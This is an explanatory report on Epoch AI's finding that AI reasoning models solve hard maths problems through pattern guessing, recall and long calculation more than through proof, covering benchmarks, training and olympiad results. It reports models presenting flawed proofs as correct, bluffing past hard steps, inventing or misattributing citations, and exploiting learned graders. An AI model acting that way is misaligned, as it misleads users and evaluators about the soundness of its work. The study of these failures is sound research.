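# Right answers without proofs: Epoch AI's 2025 finding on how AI models solve hard mathematics problems

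## The claim, and the models and tests behind it

In 2025 Greg Burnham and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in artificial intelligence, found that AI models solve hard mathematics problems by intuition and shortcuts rather than by rigorous proof. They read the models' solutions instead of only counting the right answers. A right answer often came from a pattern guessed from small cases, a result recalled from the literature or long routine calculation, and the same models did much worse when they had to write proofs.

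The models were language models that write out a long chain of working before they answer, known as reasoning models. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were among the best known in 2025.

### Finding an answer and proving it

When every pair of points on a circle is joined by a straight line, the lines divide the inside of the circle into regions. If no three lines cross at one spot inside the circle, one point gives 1 region, and two, three, four and five points give 2, 4, 8 and 16. Six points give 31, so a person who guessed from the first five cases that the count always doubles would be wrong. After checking more cases, the same person might guess the correct formula, but would have no better grounds for it than for the doubling rule. A proof supplies those grounds by showing, with no logical gap, that the formula holds for every number of points.

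The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for high-school students, awards marks mainly for proofs. On each of two days, contestants get four and a half hours to solve three problems, and human experts mark each solution from 0 to 7. Some problems ask for a proof, and others ask for a quantity or a formula. As Burnham explained for Epoch AI just before the July 2025 contest, a contestant who finds the correct answer but doesn't prove it gets at most 1 point. A model that guessed every such answer correctly would therefore get at most a seventh of the marks on those problems, compared with full marks on a test that checks only answers.

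### What FrontierMath checks

FrontierMath, Epoch's own benchmark, checks only final answers. Expert mathematicians wrote its problems, which range from advanced undergraduate to research level, and Epoch keeps nearly all of them private so that they are less likely to appear in models' training data. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. In 2025 there were 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 50 harder ones in Tier 4. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page, a June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of the problems, mostly by correcting them, and left 295 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4.

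The model can reason at length and run Python code. It then submits a small Python function, called answer(), that takes no input and returns the solution, often a whole number or a symbolic expression. The function has 30 seconds to run. A correct result earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. The prompt tells the model to explain its reasoning before it submits, but the explanation does not affect the score.

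Epoch AI checks answers by computer mainly to save labor. *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, its page for a sister benchmark of unsolved problems, explains that evaluating mathematics written in ordinary language is laborious, that even human experts make mistakes at it, and that AI graders are not yet reliable on advanced material. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* page adds that checking by computer allows evaluation at scale without people reading every proof. The same reasoning applies to the original FrontierMath, where someone would otherwise have to read hundreds of research-level arguments for each new model.

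In *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, Epoch AI's October 2025 report on a Google model, Burnham calls it a "pitfall" that a model can reach the right short answer without doing the mathematics the problem's author intended. Grading proofs on the IMO avoids this, but the IMO has only six problems a year. FrontierMath's problem writers tried to avoid it by writing problems that resist guessing.

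### How the models learned

OpenAI launched o3 and o4-mini on April 16, 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). It presented o3 as its most powerful reasoning model and o4-mini as a smaller, cheaper one that was unusually good at mathematics for its size. Both could search the web and run Python while they worked. OpenAI has since withdrawn both from ChatGPT.

Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts, is rewarded for good ones, and becomes more likely to make similar attempts. OpenAI reported using about ten times more computing power for this stage than before. It is less clear what OpenAI rewarded. In the system card, a safety document issued with the models, OpenAI describes them as learning to try different strategies and recognize their mistakes, but says little else about the training.

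A competitor published more. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, sets out the whole loop for a model called R1-Zero. Training starts from a problem whose answer the developers already know. The model writes 16 separate attempts at it, each with some working and then a final answer in a fixed place, such as a box. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward for a match. Attempts that put the working between the correct markers earn a further reward for format. The algorithm then scores each attempt against the whole group:

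advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards

A positive advantage makes the attempt more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. The loop then repeats with other problems, using 32 per step for 10,400 steps.

If all 16 attempts follow the format and 4 of them reach the right answer, each of those 4 gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each of the other 12 gets about −0.6. The advantage applies to the whole attempt, and individual steps are not scored. An attempt that derived the answer properly therefore gets the same +1.7 as one that guessed it after trying three small cases. An attempt that argued carefully for pages but dropped a minus sign in the last line gets −0.6. If all 16 attempts are right, every advantage is zero, so the reward does not correct any of them, however poor their arguments are.

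So the training loop doesn't directly reward justified steps. It can still reward them indirectly, because careful work tends to reach the right answer more often than careless work. DeepSeek's researchers saw R1-Zero start to check its own work and explore alternative approaches without being taught to, while its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school contest with whole-number answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But training rewards justification only when it helps find the answer, and not on problems where a good guess works just as well.

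DeepSeek did not grade the model's working because its researchers had found that when a second neural network assigns the rewards, the model in training can learn to exploit that network's mistakes. Ten months later, another DeepSeek team pointed out in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) that grading only the final answer can reward flawed logic or lucky errors, and that a problem of the form "prove this statement" may have no final answer to check. Their method trains a model to grade the proof itself.

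OpenAI has not made public how closely its training resembled DeepSeek's. But Burnham wrote in his IMO preview, about language models in general, that the reinforcement learning that makes them good at mathematics "relies heavily on problems with short-form answers". The loop is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for what he saw in o3 and o4-mini.

### How Burnham read the solutions

Burnham began this work on his blog, Lemmata. In February 2025 he went through each problem on that year's AIME and compared the models' solutions with those a strong human contestant would look for. He continued this practice at Epoch. For Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*, a report on a model from Elon Musk's xAI, he combined benchmark results, puzzles from his blog, and comments from Greta Panova and Bartosz Naskręcki, two professional mathematicians Epoch had hired to try the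 model. Two other mathematicians, Paata Ivanisvili and Dan Romik, did the same for the Deep Think report. xAI paid for the Grok 4 report and Google for the Deep Think report, with Epoch keeping editorial control of both.

Burnham often gave a model the same problem more than once when a single solution might mislead. He gave Deep Think two older IMO problems ten times each, and he ran o4-mini, at its high-effort setting, 100 times on one 2024 IMO problem, which it never solved.

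This is still mostly one person's interpretation. In a note to the Grok 4 report, Burnham calls his claim that the models uniformly prefer long calculation subjective and bases it on reviewing "dozens of solutions from multiple leading LLMs" (large language models). That is enough to notice a habit, but not to say what share of right answers came from guessing. He also could not always see the reasoning trace, the working a model writes before its answer. Deep Think's was hidden, so he judged from the solution it wrote afterwards. Because FrontierMath is private, he could publish few examples from the benchmark that matters most to the claim.

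In a review published the week after o3 and o4-mini launched, Burnham wrote that in mathematics they were an incremental step beyond OpenAI's earlier models, and that the progress came from improving abilities the earlier models already had. He considered them roughly level with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the best models available for mathematics, and acknowledged that OpenAI might have made more progress in other areas.

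OpenAI described the models differently in its launch post, calling them its smartest to date and reporting that o4-mini, with Python available, scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME. The two accounts can be reconciled. A contest like the AIME depends heavily on carrying out long calculations without error, so a model that has only become more reliable at calculation can gain many points there. Python also changes what the contest measures. One 2025 problem asks how many triples of whole numbers from 1 to 729 have cubes that add up to a multiple of 2,187. Solving it by hand takes some theory and a lengthy division into cases, but a script makes it easy, as Burnham noted in the Grok 4 report. OpenAI cautioned against comparing its Python scores with those of models working without tools.

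Later results supported the ranking in that April review, at least for short answers. When Epoch AI combined results from the AIME and two similar contests, o4-mini on its high setting and Gemini 2.5 Pro tied at 85%.

### Three claims in one sentence

"Intuition and shortcuts, not rigorous proof" could mean that the model guessed the answer, that it gave an argument with unjustified steps, or that its working was valid throughout but consisted of calculation, with no idea a mathematician would find interesting. Epoch's reports contain examples of all three, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

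When Deep Think did not look up the formula it needed for one sample FrontierMath problem, it succeeded only by guessing, extrapolating from small cases it had computed. Panova complained that Grok 4, in her experience, took unjustified steps in arguments that needed care. Burnham uses the term "grinding" for valid calculation without an idea. Given a geometry problem, the models he reviewed up to the summer of 2025 would usually place the figure on a coordinate grid and work through the algebra, where a good student might see that two areas are equal and be nearly done.

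A grind can be completely rigorous. AlphaProof, a Google system from 2024, solved the hardest problem on that year's IMO with what Burnham describes as a long and tedious case-by-case analysis. It writes its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so the proof had no guesses or gaps, and an IMO grader would have had no reason to take off a mark. Burnham's objection was that this style of reasoning probably won't solve most interesting problems.

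Recalled literature does not fit neatly under any of these readings. Mathematicians routinely cite known theorems, and this does not weaken a proof if the theorem exists and applies. A model that cites a result that does not exist, or that the named paper does not contain, leaves a gap in the argument.

"Intuition" is the word most likely to mislead. For the short form to agree with what Burnham wrote, the word can only mean guessing from a pattern that the model has not proved. Burnham mostly uses it for something the models lack. In the Grok 4 report he lists the lack of spatial intuition among the ways language models differ from people, and after a geometry example he concludes that for now it "seems to be uniquely human". Romik, who also worked on the reports, credited Deep Think with an "intuitive understanding of subtle concepts", but that was praise for the model's grasp of the mathematics,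 while the short form is about how models get by without proof.

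## How a model reaches a right answer without proving it

A model can reach the right answer by guessing from small cases, recalling published results or calculating at length. It can also give a flawed argument that still ends on the right number. Burnham's examples show how each happens.

### Extending a pattern from small cases

The clearest example of a guessed formula comes from one of the twelve public FrontierMath problems. The problem describes a procedure called the stack-sorting map, leaves the solver to recognize it, and asks about descents. The stack-sorting map partly sorts a list of numbers. It moves the largest number to the end, then does the same separately to the numbers that came before it and the numbers that came after it. So 2, 3, 1 becomes 2, 1, 3. A descent is a place where a smaller number directly follows a larger one, like the 1 after the 2 in that result.

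Epoch AI tried Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on a variant of this problem that arose from a slip in the original submission. A solver must find a general formula in Defant's 2020 paper or derive it again, and the rest is simple computation. When Deep Think tried to derive the formula, it succeeded only by working out the quantity for short lists, spotting a pattern and assuming that the pattern continued. Short lists take little computation, since five numbers have only 120 possible orders, and Deep Think could run code. Burnham found the computation impressive but remarked that it avoided any deeper understanding of the subject.

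The earlier example of points on a circle, which is not one of Epoch's test problems, shows what a derivation would add to such a guess. Each new line adds one region, plus one more for every line it crosses. The total is therefore

regions = crossings + lines + 1

There is one line for each pair of points. There is one crossing for each group of four points, because four points on a circle form a quadrilateral and its two diagonals cross once. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, then n points give

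C(n, 4) + C(n, 2) + 1

regions. For six points that is 15 + 15 + 1 = 31, and for ten it is 210 + 45 + 1 = 256, half of the 512 that the doubling rule, 2^(n−1), gives.

On a benchmark problem whose answer was the count at 100 points, a model that guessed this formula from eight or ten cases would get the same full credit as one that derived it by counting lines and crossings.

Models can do that kind of counting too. Problem 13 on the 2025 AIME, about chords drawn at random in a circle, depends on the same rule for regions. In the Lemmata post *AI did well on the 2025 AIME* (2025), Burnham reports that o1, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, mostly managed the required case-by-case count of crossings.

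Guessing works so well because a number can sometimes be much easier to guess than to prove correct. Daniel Litt, a mathematics professor at the University of Toronto, made this point in a video Epoch produced about FrontierMath's hardest tier. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who favors computer-checked proof, repeated it in *Proof or Bluff* (2025), a discussion thread started by Floris van Doorn. Buzzard compared writing FrontierMath problems to inventing an amazing compression algorithm, because one number has to stand for a long stretch of accurate reasoning. He supposed that this difficulty was why Epoch was offering $7,500 for each problem in the hardest tier.

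One FrontierMath problem writer, commenting on the early 2025 essay *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, said that the problems vary greatly in how easy their answers are to guess. This writer had treated resistance to guessing as a critical constraint, while Litt, who also contributed problems, had written that he did not fully take the requirement into account.

Newer models have also found shortcuts in the private problems. In January 2026 Epoch ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro on Tier 4 and asked some of the problems' authors about its solutions. *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the model solved two problems by Jay Pantone, who works in analytic combinatorics. Both solutions were valid, but Pantone noted that they used numerical shortcuts he had not intended.

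No model had solved one of the problems, and its author thought they failed for a related reason: they made a plausible assumption and never tried to prove it. The author had met the same question in research and, when forced to attempt a proof, had learned that the truth was more subtle. Here guessing led the models to a wrong answer, so checking their final answers was enough to reveal the mistake.

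### Recalling a published result

Deep Think also solved the stack-sorting problem by producing the formula from the literature. The formula was right, but Deep Think credited it to a 2000 paper by Bousquet-Mélou that does not contain it. When Epoch's evaluators asked about the source, Deep Think named the correct paper but gave the wrong journal and two broken links.

Misattributing a theorem that exists and applies is a much smaller fault than guessing a formula, but a reader can't tell a misattributed result from an invented one without looking it up. Epoch AI asked Paata Ivanisvili to try Deep Think on eight problems from his own research, and on six of them Deep Think cited work that did not exist or did not contain the result it was cited for. He found GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model, substantially better on the same problems. Dan Romik, who gave Deep Think different tasks, found its references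 accurate, including one to a recent paper he had not known about.

Models seem to use recall rather than derivation when either would work. A commenter on Lemmata's post, who had written physics questions for Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions in many subjects, reported that several draft questions could be solved either by a careful elementary argument or by remembering one obscure result. The models relied on the obscure result whenever there was one. This sometimes led to mistakes. When asked to estimate the drag that the cosmic microwave background exerts on the Earth, which takes a few steps from first principles, o1 recalled a formula that does not exist and got a wrong answer in one step.

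Problem writers find it hard to guard against recall because they do not know everything in print. One FrontierMath contributor believed that a formula his problem relied on appeared nowhere in the literature, but an AI model found it in slides he had written and forgotten. GPT-5.4 Pro later solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model appeared to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work.

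This kind of recall doesn't make a solution less rigorous, but it makes the score weaker evidence of the model's own inventiveness. Burnham treats knowledge and creativity as partly interchangeable, because someone who knows more of the earlier work has less to invent.

### A right answer from a wrong argument

In one problem from the 2024 IMO, a snail called Turbo has to cross a board with 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns, from the top row to the bottom. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, and no column holds more than one. When Turbo steps on a monster he goes back to the top, but he remembers where it was. The question is how many attempts he needs to be sure of getting across.

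Turbo can always succeed within 2,023 attempts by going straight down a different column each time, because one column has no monster. The right answer is 3, which looks implausibly small. Two attempts are not enough, because Turbo may meet a monster in the first cell he enters in the second row and, on his next attempt, another in the first cell he enters in the third row.

In a strategy that always works within three attempts, Turbo first walks along the second row until he finds its monster. The rest of that monster's column is safe. If the monster is not at either end of the row, Turbo can get into the column below it by going around on the left or the right. The third row has only one monster, so it can block only one of these routes. If Turbo picks the blocked route on his second attempt, he takes the other on his third.

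If the monster is at the end of the row, Turbo's second attempt follows a staircase diagonally down the board, away from that edge. He either reaches the bottom or meets a monster, in which case he knows the rest of that monster's row is safe. On his third attempt he goes down the part of the staircase he has already tested, turns back along that row to the edge column, and goes straight down, because that column's only monster is in the second row.

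Epoch AI gave Deep Think this problem ten times. In four tries it answered 3, each time with a wrong argument. It proposed going down two neighboring columns to find their monsters, then tried to prove that some third attempt must succeed, without saying what that attempt was. If the two monsters sit diagonally next to each other, Turbo cannot zigzag between them and the plan fails. In four other tries Deep Think answered 2,022, which improves on the obvious strategy by just one attempt.

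Grok 4 similarly reached the correct answer, 3, in several of its ten tries. Its plan was to find the monsters in two neighboring columns and zigzag between them on the third attempt, which did not cover the diagonal case. Burnham counted all ten tries as failures in Epoch AI's Grok 4 report, but a program that checked only the number would have marked several correct.

Oddly, Deep Think often reached this implausible number with no strategy behind it. The problem and its solution were public before the model's training data ended, so it may have memorized the answer without the argument, but Epoch could not tell whether it had. Burnham therefore did not count right answers as evidence of new reasoning on the two older IMO problems he used, though he thought failures could still reveal the model's limits.

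Luck is a simpler explanation for another of Burnham's examples. MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions, gave each model four tries at every problem on the 2025 AIME. On Problem 14, a difficult geometry question, o1 submitted the correct answer once, but Burnham read the solution and found the reasoning completely wrong.

The physics question writer described the same thing in the comments on that post. This person had often seen models produce completely wrong working and then a correct answer with no clear connection to it. Sometimes roughly correct working ended in a wrong answer. The commenter suspected that models tend toward answers that resemble ones they have seen before. This is only one person's suspicion, though it would fit a training process that rewards the answer regardless of the working.

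### Long calculation

Problem 9 on the same AIME takes the parabola y = x² − 4, rotates it 60° counterclockwise around the origin, and asks where the two curves meet in the lower right quarter of the plane. Up to the summer of 2025, the models that solved it did so by applying the standard rotation formula, which turns the second curve into

x² + 2√3 xy + 3y² + 2√3 x − 2y − 16 = 0

They then replaced y with x² − 4 and got

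3x⁴ + 2√3 x³ − 25x² − 6√3 x + 40 = 0

and solved that.

A strong contestant can avoid nearly all of this. The parabola is symmetric about the y-axis, so rotating it by 60° produces the same curve as reflecting it in the line y = −√3 x. Reflection leaves points on that line fixed, so the two curves meet where the line crosses the original parabola. The x-coordinates of those points satisfy the quadratic x² + √3 x − 4 = 0, which is a factor of the models' fourth-degree equation. Both methods give x = (√19 − √3)/2.

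The longer solution is a grind, but each line follows from the one before, so it takes no logical shortcut.

The gap between the two styles was wider on a problem from the HMMT, another high-school contest. The task is to find the probability that the line through two random points inside a regular hexagon crosses a pair of opposite edges. The official solution answers a similar question for a triangle, uses that result for a rectangle, and then builds up to the hexagon. Grok 4, the first model to solve the problem in MathArena's tests, put the hexagon on a coordinate grid, described the possible lines with four coordinates, and calculated the answer as a four-dimensional volume with a quadruple integral.

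Burnham wrote in Epoch AI's report, "This isn't a bad solution!" He thought a student would probably run out of time trying it, but that in some ways it was more certain to work than the elegant solution. Coordinates and calculus let people replace a subtle argument with a reliable procedure.

Checking only final answers also catches flawed working more reliably when a model calculates at length than when it guesses, because an error in a long calculation usually makes the answer wrong. On Problem 5 of the AIME, OpenAI's o3-mini had to list the sets of four different digits from 1 to 8 that add up to 18. In one of its four tries, it listed eight sets, three of which add up to 17, and so got the final count wrong. The working and the answer are much more often both right or both wrong in a calculation like this than in an extrapolation, where a model can reach a right answer without any argument.

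By October 2025 the habit was weakening in geometry. Deep Think solved the parabola problem using the fact that a rotation does not change a point's distance from the origin, which kept the algebra short. Burnham had not seen a model do this before. He saw no similar change outside geometry and suggested that Google might have trained the model on output from AlphaGeometry, its specialized geometry system.

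### Chosen examples and hidden working

Burnham picked these cases, so they show that each route exists but not how common it is. He used the snail problem because it needs creativity and he had already studied other models' attempts at it. He used the stack-sorting problem, the best-documented case of a guessed formula, because it was public, but he says it is more straightforward than the problems Epoch aims for even in the lower tiers.

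For the private problems, there are only scattered remarks from authors, and these differ. Pantone saw shortcuts he hadn't intended. But when Deep Think solved a Tier 4 problem that Epoch had not previously credited any model with solving, the problem's author, Jonathan Novak, said the model had followed exactly the approach he had in mind. Romik wrote two new problems in the style of Tier 4. Deep Think solved one with something between a proof and a guess, by recognizing which known techniques applied and using them heuristically.

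The funding of the reports seems a smaller concern. xAI and Google would presumably have preferred a finding that their models reason well, so any pressure from them would have worked against the actual finding. In the report that xAI paid for, Burnham also called some of xAI's performance charts misleading.

Deep Think's reasoning trace is hidden, so a gap in a written solution may reflect a gap in the model's working, or the model may simply have left something out. In some solutions, the model mentions "the thought process" or "the thought block", apparently meaning that trace. In some of these, it seems to have believed its hidden argument was sound until it found a hole while writing it up.

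Grok 4 shows how much finding an answer can differ from proving it. On the 2025 IMO, most of its answers gave a final result with no justification. xAI then found that a short prompt it had used in training made the model write much longer answers. The missing justifications therefore did not prove that the model had no argument, but the longer answers still scored poorly. Bartosz Naskręcki, a mathematician who tried Grok 4 for Epoch, found its reasoning "full of gaps" even when he pressed it to justify a conclusion.

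*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, written by a former IMO silver medalist, reports that o3-mini went in circles on problems that needed a proof when he tried it in the ordinary chat window, and expresses doubt that more time would help. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician and the main developer of FrontierMath, replied that he had the reasoning traces from the run in which OpenAI reported a score of 32% on FrontierMath, compared with 11% in Epoch's own test. He said the traces were extremely long and showed the model carrying on a kind of dialogue with itself. It did a pretty good job of catching its own errors and fabrications and backing up until it found a path it was confident in.

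This counts against the idea that the model jumped to its answers. It rejected many of its own bad steps before submitting an answer, and the essay's author noted that this surprised him. Even so, a model can assign high confidence to an unproven formula that has passed ten checks, and Glazer did not report how many of the successful traces contained a full derivation. He was still writing up his analysis and asking the problems' authors what they thought of the traces.

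Outsiders can see no more of a model's working now than in 2025. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of papers in which its model solved open mathematical problems, but only ten of the proofs came with the prompts OpenAI had used and a compressed summary of the model's attempts (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). A mathematician can check a published proof without knowing how the model found it, but when the model gives only a number, any reason to believe it has to come from the working.

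## What happened when models had to write proofs

### The 2025 US olympiad

The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) has the same format as the IMO. In March 2025 the MathArena team, from ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, began testing reasoning models on that year's problems within hours of their release. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues describe the test in *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), which gave van Doorn's discussion thread its name.

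Each model had four tries at every problem and was asked for a complete, detailed proof. Two judges independently marked the answers to each problem. The panel's four judges all had experience on a national IMO team or in the last round of selection for one.

All six models in the first round scored below 5%, or about 2 points out of 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released before the contest but tested a little later, scored about 25%. The team then added three models that came out after the contest, and o3 scored 22%, o4-mini 19% and a newer version of DeepSeek's R1 30%. Gemini and these three models got most of their points on the two easiest problems. On Problem 1, o4-mini averaged 6.3 points out of 7, but it scored nothing on four of the others.

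These scores are far below the 85% that o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached on the AIME and similar contests. The need for a proof explains only part of the gap, because USAMO problems are also harder. The judges' notes on what went wrong are better evidence of how the models handle proofs.

The judges recorded the first mistake in each failed solution. The most common kind was flawed logic, and o3-mini in particular often called a step trivial when the whole proof depended on it. Models also assumed that patterns in small cases held in general, which can be enough for full marks on a short-answer test. Their algebra and arithmetic were mostly sound.

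Some mistakes seem to come directly from training on checkable answers. Problem 5 asks for all positive whole numbers k with a certain property, and the answer is every even number. QwQ, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, worked out that all even numbers have the property, but then concluded that the answer had to be a single number and put only "2" in its final box.

The judges also noticed that people who fail to solve an olympiad problem usually know it, while the models almost always presented their attempts as correct solutions. The exceptions were two attempts at Problem 2 in which o3 wrote that it could not give a rigorous solution.

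### A step the models never found

Burnham used that same Problem 2 to ask what the models were missing. In the problem, P is a polynomial of degree n with real coefficients, a nonzero constant term and no repeated roots, and k is a whole number smaller than n. Solvers are to assume that every polynomial of degree k that divides P has at least one coefficient equal to 0, and prove that P has a root that is not a real number.

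Most human solutions begin by reducing the problem to the case n = k + 1. Suppose that case is proved, and that some P of higher degree has only real roots. Multiplying the factors for any k + 1 of those roots gives a polynomial Q. Any polynomial of degree k that divides Q also divides P, so it has a zero coefficient. Q therefore meets the conditions of the proved case and must have a nonreal root. This is a contradiction, because every root of Q is a root of P and therefore real.

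When k is 2, this step does most of the work. Q has three real roots a, b and c, and one of its divisors is

(x − a)(x − b) = x² − (a + b)x + ab

P has a nonzero constant term, so neither a nor b is 0. Then ab is not 0, so a + b must be 0. The same argument for a and c gives a + c = 0. Then b = c, which contradicts the condition that no root repeats. Proving the result for larger values of k takes a further idea.

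In Lemmata's *The Inferences We Make Along the Way*, written soon after o3 and o4-mini came out, Burnham reports that no model on MathArena made the reduction. He sampled Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini (on its high setting) dozens more times, and neither made it. Both models and o3 also left it out when he asked them to list as many observations about the problem as they could. But o4-mini could correctly explain why the step made sense when he asked about it directly.

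Burnham thought the most likely explanation was that nobody had trained these models directly on proofs. Students often see the reduction in algebra classes, where it is a standard step, but it rarely comes up in problems that ask for a number. He acknowledged that he might be underestimating the step's difficulty, or that a better prompt might get the models to use it. The obstacle did not last long, as Google announced in May 2025 that Deep Think had solved the problem.

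### Why proofs are hard to reward

The obvious remedy is to train models on proofs, but reinforcement learning needs a reward, and a program can't check an ordinary proof the way it checks a numerical answer. A developer could ask mathematicians to judge many proofs, train a second model to imitate their judgments, and use that model to assign the rewards.

Burnham expected this to teach models to bluff. Written proofs leave out details that a competent reader could fill in, so a sound proof and a flawed one can look much alike. If the grader even occasionally accepts "this is obvious" in place of the hard step, the model being trained is rewarded for writing it and learns to write it more often. He noted that people do this too, and that mathematicians jokingly call it "proof by intimidation." Some models he had used seemed to have learned it already. DeepSeek had encountered the same kind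 of exploitation on problems with short answers, which are easier to grade.

Results from Petrov and colleagues on the MathArena team suggest that an AI grader would have been easy to fool in 2025. They asked three models to mark the USAMO solutions, giving each the marking scheme and a correct solution. Human judges gave o3-mini's proofs an average of 0.9 points out of 42, while o3-mini gave them 19.5. A model trained against that grader would have received nearly half marks for almost worthless proofs. The o4-mini grader came much closer to the human marks but favored solutions from OpenAI's own models. None of the three was specially trained to grade, so the results don't show how well a purpose-built grader could do.

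Burnham saw some hope in Gemini 2.5 Pro, which judged proofs better than earlier models. He also suggested rewarding specific steps from an outline, as teachers do when marking homework. For example, a point for writing "n = k + 1" is hard to earn by bluffing, because a solution that contains it is probably on the right track.

### Five proofs at the IMO

Before the IMO in July 2025, Burnham gave a 60% chance that at least one language model would solve three problems. He gave a 5% chance to a creative solution, or to any solution of Problem 3 or Problem 6, which are usually the hardest. Experimental models from OpenAI and Google then solved Problems 1 to 5 with proofs, scoring 35 out of 42 and reaching the gold-medal standard.

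Public models did much worse. The best of them on MathArena, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored only 32%, even though it wrote 32 solutions for each attempt and compared them in a knockout tournament to choose which to submit.

In Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), Burnham argues that the gold medals provided little evidence of new abilities because the problems were unusually easy. He relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, on whose scale 50 means brutally hard.

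| Problem | Rating | What it takes, in Burnham's view | What the experimental models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | One geometric insight | Proved it with a lot of algebra |
| 2 | 20 | Long, routine geometry | Worked through it |
| 3 | 25 | Following up the obvious substitutions | Took much the same path as people |
| 4 | 15 | Analysis of many cases | Took much the same path as people |
| 5 | 15 | Doing the obvious thing | Took much the same path as people |
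| 6 | 50 | Creativity, abstraction and a long argument | Did not find the right answer |

Only one other IMO since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or lower. Problem 3 was therefore much easier than its place in the contest suggests, and easier than the USAMO problem about polynomials, which Chen rated 30 and Deep Think had already solved. On this view, the event that Burnham had given a 5% chance happened because the contest, by chance, had more easy problems than usual.

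Problem 1 fits this account less well. It was the easiest for people, but no public model solved it on MathArena. In the problem, dots arranged in a triangle must be covered by n straight lines. When n is at least 4, one of the lines must run along a side of the triangle, and removing it leaves the same problem with n − 1 lines. Chen's solution makes this reduction in one sentence. The experimental models also justified it, but they needed paragraphs of algebra, which Burnham attributed to their lack of spatial intuition. The models he tested a few months earlier had failed to find the idea of reducing the polynomial problem to a smaller case.

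Burnham credited the medal-winning models with a real accomplishment, which he called reliability. Each experimental model had a single submission and left no logical gap in any of its five proofs. A model with an independent 80% chance of writing a valid proof for each problem would get all five right only about a third of the time.

Burnham's argument holds for creativity, since none of the five problems needed much of it, but it undersells the result as evidence of better proof-writing. Models had lacked reliable proof-writing in March, when their common failures were skipped steps and false claims of success. Someone who wants a proof gains little from a model that has the right idea but can't be trusted to justify it. Burnham himself had written in his earlier preview that a gold or silver medal for a language model would mean that such models were improving at proofs.

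There is some evidence that public models already had this ability. A UCLA professor reported getting a gold-medal performance from Gemini 2.5 Pro without further training, using only software that called the model repeatedly. If so, models that had the right idea failed to write a sound proof partly because they did too little checking before they answered.

Harder problems still defeated the version of Deep Think that Google released to the public. Epoch AI gave it a problem from the 2024 IMO, rated 40, about functions f on the rational numbers. For every x and y, at least one of two equations must hold:

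f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y  or  f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y)

The task is to find the largest possible number of different values of f(r) + f(−r). The answer is 2. The function f(x) = 2⌊x⌋ − x, where ⌊x⌋ is x rounded down to a whole number, reaches this maximum, since f(r) + f(−r) is 0 when r is a whole number and −2 otherwise. The hard part is proving that no function gives more than two values, because the proof must account for both equations at once.

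Deep Think failed in all ten tries. In nine it answered 1, claiming that f(r) + f(−r) is always 0, and it often invented citations to support false statements that would have made the problem easier. In the tenth it found a function for which f(r) + f(−r) takes two values, but it assumed without proof that two was the maximum. The failure is more surprising because Google had generated training data for Deep Think with AlphaProof, which solved this problem in 2024. But the model tested was not the one that won gold, and it scored 61% on the 2025 contest by Google's own grading.

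A year later, the IMO was no longer much of a test for AI models. Richard Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that a model from the Chinese company RedNote had scored 42 out of 42. According to the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA (2026), RedNote sent its solutions to the contest's organizers for grading, Huawei also announced a perfect score, and only seven of the 666 human contestants got one.

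### Research problems with referees

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, tests AI systems on problems from its contributors' own work whose solutions nobody has published. Its first batch, in February 2026, was informal. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organizers found some of the AI solutions nearly impossible to check and could not always tell how much people had helped. OpenAI says in *First Proof submissions* that for some problems it presented the best of a few attempts, as chosen by people.

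The organizers ran every test in the second batch themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten problems from ten fields, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. Four systems had 24 hours and no human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times to plan, write and check a solution. Two or three specialists refereed each of the 39 submissions without knowing which system had written it.

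At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems, meaning that its proof was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed on five. ProofCouncil, a harness built mainly on that model, passed on six, and a technical fault took away its chance at another. ProofCouncil's proof for a problem about random heat flow impressed the referees. It used a different approach from the human proof and established a somewhat stronger intermediate result.

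The failures resembled those of 2025. Referees repeatedly found that systems proved the routine parts in great detail but justified the hardest step only with a phrase like "standard arguments" or a citation to a paper that did not contain the claim. On a geometry problem by Larry Guth, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro based its proof on a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove. It attributed the theorem to one of Guth's earlier papers, which contains no such theorem. On the heat-flow problem, the same model cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere. The organizers thought a non-specialist would struggle to find this error.

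By then the bluffing was harder to detect because it appeared in otherwise competent research mathematics. Some correct proofs also had serious faults of scholarship. One followed a published paper by Richard Schwartz almost line by line in places, including its labels, without citing it.

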